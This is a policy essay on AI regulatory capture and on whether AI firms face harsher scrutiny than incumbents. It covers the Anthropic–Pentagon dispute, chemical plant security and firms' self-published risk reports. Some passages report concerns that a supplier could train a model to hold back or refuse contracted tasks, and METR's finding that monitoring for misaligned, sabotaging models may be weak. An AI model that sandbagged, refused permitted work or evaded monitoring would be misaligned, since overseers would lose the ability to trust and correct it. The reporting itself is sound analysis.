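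In an October post, David Sacks wrote that some ideas in a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced part of the post. He objected to a threshold that would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. He estimated that leading models use about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

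A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost about $300,000 in ten years. But developers also learn to get more out of each calculation, so a threshold high enough to exempt every start-up might miss a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially downloadable ones whose safeguards users can remove. An exemption for small developers is therefore good for competition but not necessarily for the public.

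Anthropic's position in the market gives critics another reason for suspicion. Karpf wrote in September that the company was winning the AI race, and a leader may be happy to see everyone slow down. Anthropic has already brought in outside evaluators and adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. One expert in the 2024 interviews said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them.

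The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) goes further and accuses the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they can form a cartel. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down raise that worry, as the hardwood producers did when they shared prices in the 1920s. A slowdown that Congress imposed on all of them would be different, because the companies could not set its terms privately or abandon it when it became unprofitable.

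However, parts of the plan are odd choices for a company that only wants protection. A waiting period most hurts the company with the strongest new model, which may well be Anthropic, and gives its rivals time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Firms that invite regulation often ask for the opposite on both points. Amodei could still drop these positions in negotiations with Congress, so the text of a bill would be better evidence than an essay.

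Some critics find the plan too weak. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate a slowdown with China. He and his colleagues estimate that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though this figure comes from their own model and is very uncertain. Their support for much of the plan shows that people with no AI products to protect can favour these rules.

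Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). This would spare start-ups the fixed costs of approval, because a company would pay only if its product did harm. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

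Liability might not make AI companies pay for safeguards against the largest disasters. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 billion and reduces the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It is worth $100 billion to the public, so the company should pay for it. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, however much damage it does. The safeguard therefore saves its owners only $10 billion, and they would rather take the risk. Liability works much better for smaller harms, such as a chatbot giving one patient dangerous advice.

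Sacks's remedy could also be harder on AI firms than Amodei's in one respect. Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. New European rules will apply strict liability to defective software from 9 December.

### The accusers' interests

Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly when they come from companies that stand to gain. Sacks, who says the plan would hurt start-ups, co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has accused larger AI companies of seeking capture, helped fund the super PAC that fights state AI laws. Public Citizen campaigns for federal regulation of AI and is one of the groups behind the November lawsuit, reported by Claims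 Journal, against OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and he has a great deal of money at stake in how Congress responds.

This doesn't make any of them wrong, but it is a reason to check what each side leaves out. Sacks says little about who would stop a dangerous model before it did harm, and Amodei does not settle in his outline how small developers would avoid the cost.

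Some critics of AI companies want strict rules but do not want the companies to help write them. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation. Excluding the companies would reduce the risk of capture, but legislators would still need technical advice, and much of the expertise is inside the companies.

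### Whether new AI laws invite capture

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, would avoid the problem by passing few laws about AI. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that societies greet a new technology with wonder, then come to fear it, and then legislate. He finds this pattern in reactions to the printing press, the elevator and comic books.

He thinks such laws invite capture for two reasons. The first is Stigler's point that a few large winners organise more readily than many small losers. The second is that legislators can't predict how the technology will develop, so they turn to the firms that make it for advice. He expects firms like Google and Facebook to shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. A bad rule is then hard to remove because agencies must follow so many procedures to change it.

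Dickinson would rely mainly on existing general laws, such as those on fraud, defamation and negligence. Judges can apply these to a chatbot case by case, and because the laws bind everyone, a single industry has less chance to tailor them. This is the strongest part of his argument, since a law against fraud does not need a new definition of AI every year and applies equally to OpenAI and a start-up.

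But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, and they depend on evidence that the company may be hiding. American negligence law already existed when DuPont kept quiet about C8, but decades passed before a lawsuit brought the documents out. Large companies can also afford better lawyers and can settle the cases they expect to lose.

His argument about timing also conflicts with Wansley's, that a young industry is easier to regulate before it has grown rich and made allies. If Wansley is right, waiting gives AI firms more power to shape any law that eventually passes. The rise from 304 to 1,024 lobbying clients in three years suggests that legislators who wait will face more pressure. The rise may also support Dickinson, because much of that lobbying was probably a response to the prospect of new laws.

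Dickinson's case is most persuasive for harms that existing law already covers and courts can remedy. An irreversible disaster is where it persuades least, because there may be nobody left to compensate or no company rich enough to pay.

### Applying the checklist

The table applies the six questions for judging a charge of capture to Amodei's proposals and to the lack of a general federal law on AI safety, and the results differ for the two accusations.

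| Question | Amodei's proposals as a barrier to rivals | Lack of federal law as corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions, and is there a pattern? | None yet, since Congress has not enacted them | Several years without a law, and a 2025 presidential order against state AI laws |
| What does the public interest require? | Depends on how dangerous frontier and smaller models are | Depends on the same thing |
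| What has policy moved away from? | Nothing so far | Unclear, but state laws offer a comparison |
| What did firms do, and with what intent? | Amodei published essays and, according to Sacks, Anthropic wrote a bill. Intent to exclude rivals is unproven | Lobbying and election spending are on record, but firms want different things |
| Could this have caused the change? | There is no change to explain | Possibly, but congressional deadlock and fear of China could have done so too |
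| Is the public still better off than with no regulation? | Depends largely on which firms the law covers | State and general laws still give some protection |

Sacks's charge is premature because nobody has enacted the proposal, so it can't have led to capture yet. The charge may turn out to be a good prediction, and a legislator could reasonably use it to demand a higher threshold or an exemption for start-ups.

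The opposite charge offers more to examine because it concerns decisions that officials have already made. The best candidate for capture among these is the presidential order of December 2025. Tanglis and O'Grady describe it as an attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and note that Senator Ted Cruz had failed to get a similar measure through Congress earlier that year. An accuser would need to find out which companies asked for the order, whether officials would have issued it anyway, and which useful state laws it weakened or prevented. Blaming the whole industry would also be wrong, since Amodei publicly opposed the congressional measure.

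## AI firms and established firms compared on similar conduct

Industry-wide totals for lobbying, fines or newspaper articles don't separate how critics treat a company from what the company does. A fairer test of the double-standard charge is to compare what happened to an AI firm and an established firm that did roughly the same thing. The charge holds if their conduct was similar and nothing else about the firms justifies the difference in treatment. Military work, chemical hazards and research on the dangers a firm itself creates all allow such comparisons, though none is a perfect match.

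### Military work

In 2017 Google began supplying the Pentagon with AI software for Project Maven, which at that stage picked out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that commitment in February 2025.

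Raytheon and Lockheed Martin have sold targeting systems for decades without a staff revolt comparable to Google's. People who join Raytheon know that it makes missiles, while many of Google's engineers had joined a search company. Palantir, also a newcomer to defence, later took a leading role in Maven without a protest on that scale. The employees' surprise therefore explains the revolt at Google better than the company's age does.

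Other newcomers had to sue to enter the market. In April 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force over its plan to buy 36 rocket cores, without competition, from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The Air Force had a respectable reason to prefer the older supplier, since it had not yet certified SpaceX's rocket to carry military satellites, some of which cost more than $1 billion. They settled in January 2015, when the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition. The Air Force certified the rocket that May.

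Palantir sued the Army in June 2016 over its plan to pay a contractor to develop a new system for intelligence data. A 1994 law required agencies to consider existing commercial products first. A judge ruled for Palantir that October, an appeals court agreed in 2018, and in 2019 Palantir won the contract over Raytheon.

Both cases are good evidence that military purchasing favoured incumbents. They don't show that anyone scrutinised the newcomers' conduct more harshly, because the companies' complaint was that officials would not consider their products. The courts also offered a remedy, at least to companies that could afford to sue their largest potential customer.

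### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most serious clash between an AI firm and the US government is over limits on military use of the firm's product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without human control. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

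That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

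After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March. Pentagon instructions from 2012 had described supply chain risk as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company ever to receive the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

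The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's order, Hegseth's ban and a designation under a 2010 law | A designation under a 2018 law |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocked the measures | 8 April: court declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
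| Latest known position | Government's appeal open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided in November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. According to the evidence, Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Lin also noted that the same official emailed Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

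The appeals court in Washington deferred much more to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department thought its contract allowed, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

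The judges were partly considering different dangers. Anthropic cannot interfere with a finished model on a military network, but it also trains the replacement, and it could in principle train that model to hold back. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which reduces the danger, but a test can miss rare behaviour. However, every AI supplier could train a model to hold back, and the government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than other models. The government still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because of what the company had said in public.

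For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. The California ruling set aside the wider measures against other agencies' use of Claude and contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. In September the department was preparing to move its classified AI work to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

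On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent reported in October that a group of 17 former officials from both parties supports a rehearing and thinks the decision will "threaten all defense contractors".

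### What happens when an established contractor refuses

Established contractors also withhold things the Pentagon wants. Lockheed Martin controls much of the technical data that military mechanics would need to repair the F-35 without the company's help. Officials have complained for years and tried to negotiate for the data, but they have not labelled Lockheed a supply chain risk. RTX remained one of the largest contractors after its 2024 settlement over foreign bribery and inflated prices. Nobody accused Anthropic of fraud, but the response to it was much harsher.

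The F-35 comparison is imperfect because Lockheed's control of the data affects who can repair the aircraft, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out some lawful operations. A closer match would be a missile maker that forbade the use of its missiles in certain wars, and the large contractors are not known for doing that. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a poor reason to stop Boeing from using Claude for its payroll.

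Being new does not explain the Pentagon's harsh treatment of Anthropic either, because OpenAI is also a young company and announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he could choose from many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, but only Lockheed Martin makes the F-35. The episode is strong evidence that the government punished one AI company for defying it, and much weaker evidence of bias against AI companies in general. It also suggests that the military's dependence on a contractor gives that contractor some protection.

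### Chemical hazards

Like a tank of chlorine, an AI model that could help someone make a weapon has legitimate uses, but a criminal could misuse it. AI companies and outside researchers test for this danger by asking a model questions written by experts, or by comparing how far one group of people gets with the model and a similar group gets without it.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Newer models are more capable, so this result doesn't show that they are safe. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treats that model as having reached the company's own risk threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

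The federal government used to check security at chemical plants directly. It set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007, according to GAO. A plant with more than a set quantity of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then decided whether the plant was at high risk and needed a security plan. About 3,200 sites were considered high-risk, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*.

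The law behind the programme expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, 2023). CISA can no longer inspect plants or make them carry out their security plans and offers only voluntary help, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. Murray, then the CISA official in charge of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the lapse left the country without such regulation for the first time in 15 years.

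Congress had still not revived the programme by January 2026. That month, Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported on a budget document proposing to cut $40 million and 178 posts, partly because the programme had ended. The $40 million works out to about $12,500 a year for each high-risk site. Plants must still obey environmental and workplace rules on dangerous chemicals, but regulators wrote those rules mainly to prevent accidents rather than attacks.

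The lapse supports the defenders' suspicion that an old, well-understood hazard can lose a safeguard without much public protest. It does not show that chemical companies used their influence to escape regulation. The American Chemistry Council and the distributors' association want the programme back, according to 3E, a firm that advises companies on chemical rules. Someone could accuse the council of wanting security costs that small rivals can't afford, as Sacks accuses Anthropic, but the near-unanimous House vote suggests a simpler explanation, that most people who looked at the programme thought it was useful.

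A chlorine tank stays in one place, where guards and fences protect it fairly well, whereas nobody can recall an AI model that people have downloaded. But nobody doubts that stolen or released chlorine can kill, while researchers still disagree about how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities. These differences justify different safeguards, but they don't explain why a country would have no security inspections at its chemical plants.

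### What firms publish about their own dangers

AI companies have started to publish reports on the risk that their own models might cause a disaster. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act harmfully on their own and contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's reviewers saw drafts that still contained the passages Anthropic removed from the public version (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

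METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report in March on similar terms. It also persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, from very low to low. METR published a critical response on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great damage, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. If so, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as the models improve. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling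 out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a mild form of a familiar problem, in which a company chooses which of its findings other people see. Here, though, an outsider had read the missing examples and could publicly warn readers.

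Exxon is the obvious comparison from the oil industry, because its advertisements cast doubt on what its own scientists had published. Journal reviewers checked the research, but nobody outside the company was responsible for comparing it with the company's public statements. The contrast drew sustained attention only after journalists investigated it in 2015, decades after the early research. Anthropic's report received a detailed public critique within about two months.

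Anthropic's account of its own hazards received quicker and closer scrutiny than Exxon's did, but Anthropic had invited it, and the critique probably left the public better informed. That treatment seems fair to Anthropic, and the more natural complaint is that no one read Exxon's files in the same way in 1985. METR's access depends partly on the companies' cooperation, so a firm that tires of bad reviews may be able to stop them.

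### Two firms that differ only in age

Two hypothetical companies, Elder, founded in 1926, and Younger, founded in 2023, make the same industrial cleaner in identical plants, sell the same amount and have equally honest managers. Each runs a safety test, gets a worrying result and does not disclose it. There seems to be no good reason to investigate only one of them, since the cleaner would make their customers equally ill.

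The judgement changes if other facts differ. If Elder has promptly reported 50 bad results in the past, an inspector has some reason to think that it made a mistake this time. If it has hidden results before, as DuPont did, it deserves more suspicion than Younger. Younger's managers may never have dealt with the EPA and might not have known that they had to report the test, which partly excuses the company. In each case, the judgement depends on the company's record or what its managers knew, and its founding date is only a rough guide to either.

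Defenders of AI firms are therefore right that newness alone doesn't justify harsher treatment. But their argument depends on the stronger claim that no relevant difference separates AI firms from incumbents. Critics have proposed several such differences, and the same thought experiment helps test each one. If a difference matters, it should matter just as much when an old company has it.

### Differences that might justify closer attention

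Critics often point to how much harm AI might do and how quickly. An AI company can release a model to millions of people in an afternoon, whereas a chemical maker may need years to build enough plants to supply that many. Officials could have very little time to react if the worst fears about AI are correct, and even a small chance of such a disaster would justify a great deal of attention.

Defenders can reply that AI's worst harms are still hypothetical, whereas oil already contributes to climate change. Lockheed Martin also builds nuclear missiles, which could kill millions of people within an hour. But the missile example also supports the critics, because governments guard nuclear weapons extremely closely, and a president rather than the manufacturer decides whether to use them. The scale and speed of the harm a product could cause can justify exceptional controls on it, regardless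 of its maker's age. In AI, this justifies such controls only for the most capable models, and only to the extent that the danger is real, which is what the two sides disagree about most.

A related argument is that AI products are less tested than older ones. An inspection is most valuable where it is likely to reveal something important that nobody knows. Suppose an inspector has time for one visit:

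expected lives saved = chance of finding a fatal fault × deaths the fault would cause

Suppose an old refinery has a 50% chance of a fault that would kill ten people, so an inspector's visit would save five lives on average. A new kind of plant has only a 1% chance of a fault, but the fault would kill 2,000, so a visit there would save 20. The inspector should go to the new plant. If several visits find nothing and the chance falls to 0.1%, another visit would save only two lives, and the inspector should return to the refinery.

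Limited experience with a product can therefore justify extra scrutiny for a time, but the scrutiny should decrease as evidence accumulates. Older products can also be untested. Thousands of chemicals have been on sale for decades without a full EPA evaluation, and by this reasoning some of them deserve scrutiny before a well-studied AI model does.

Another proposed difference is that AI lacks settled liability rules and routine inspection. When a refinery leaks, officials have a right to enter, and judges can draw on many earlier cases. American courts are still working out when a chatbot counts as a product and who must pay for the harm it causes. Meanwhile, reporters and campaigners do some of the checking that inspectors do in other industries.

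The lack of formal oversight is a fair defence of the attention AI firms receive at present, but reporters are poor substitutes for inspectors because they can't demand a company's records. The argument therefore supports creating proper inspections for AI, after which some of the extra press attention would no longer be justified. The same argument applies to older industries. Offshore drilling had a regulator before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but some of the rules it enforced were weak. High-risk chemical plants also warrant closer public attention on this reasoning, because they have had no federal security inspections under the lapsed programme since 2023.

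Critics also worry that AI concentrates power in a few companies. Market concentration doesn't distinguish AI from defence very well. The Pentagon relies on a single shipyard for its aircraft carriers, but Hegseth could replace Anthropic within months. The worry is more persuasive when it concerns what AI allows its owner to do. Surveillance that once required thousands of analysts might need only a small staff with a capable model.

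Both sides in the Pentagon dispute made a version of this argument. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and Amodei had warned in an essay about "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If they are right about the technology, anyone who controls a powerful model needs close scrutiny. That includes the government and any established contractor that builds the model into its weapons, as well as the firm that developed it.

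The last difference is that AI companies themselves say their products may be dangerous. A company that warns of a possible catastrophe and continues its work can't later claim it didn't know the risk, and it would be strange for regulators to ignore the warning. But if the public punishes companies for such warnings, others will learn not to give them.

Critics can avoid most of that problem by treating a company's warning as a good reason to inspect its product, and similar products from companies that have said nothing, but not as a reason to fine the company. A company is more blameworthy if it knows about a danger and continues without adequate care, whether or not it says so in public. DuPont knew a great deal about C8 and told its workers and neighbours very little. By this standard it deserved at least as much scrutiny as a company that publishes its worries, but it escaped that scrutiny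 for years because outsiders did not know what it knew.

Several of these differences are therefore relevant, and the fourth premise is false if it means that nothing could justify closer attention to frontier AI. But none of them justifies every kind of extra scrutiny. The possibility of catastrophe is a reason to test a model for dangerous abilities, but not a reason to criticize an AI company's lobbying dinners more than Lockheed Martin's. For ordinary conduct such as lobbying, hiring former officials or funding professors, the defenders have a much stronger case for equal treatment.

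### More scrutiny for incumbents, or less for newcomers

Officials could close an unjustified gap in scrutiny by watching newcomers less or incumbents more. The choice depends on whether the scrutiny is worth its cost. Suppose a regulator inspects eight of ten new firms and two of ten old ones, though all are equally risky. If each inspection costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of harm, inspecting more of the old firms is the better way to close the gap.

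| Policy | New firms inspected | Old firms inspected | Cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Present policy | 8 | 2 | $10 million | $50 million |
| Inspect fewer new firms | 2 | 2 | $4 million | $20 million |
| Inspect more old firms | 8 | 8 | $16 million | $80 million |
| Same budget, shared equally | 5 | 5 | $10 million | $50 million |

Every change in the table treats the two groups alike, but cutting inspections of new firms saves $6 million and allows $30 million of extra harm, while spending another $6 million on inspecting old firms prevents $30 million of harm. If each inspection prevented only $500,000 of harm, the regulator should instead inspect fewer firms of both kinds. The unfairness is the same in either case, so the regulator can't use it to decide which policy is better.

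A congressional committee that holds another hearing on chemical plants may have to drop one on AI, so dividing its limited attention equally would mean somewhat less scrutiny for newcomers. But some checks on established firms would take little of that attention. Congress could restore the chemical security programme, which the industry itself supports, or require chemical makers to let an independent reviewer read their unpublished safety studies, much as METR reads Anthropic's unredacted reports.

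Other unequal treatment should stop. If Judge Lin is right that the government punished Anthropic for its opinions, the remedy is to end that punishment, not to punish Lockheed Martin for its opinions too. An honest inspection can protect the public at an old company as well as a new one, but such retaliation has no benefit that would justify extending it to anyone else.
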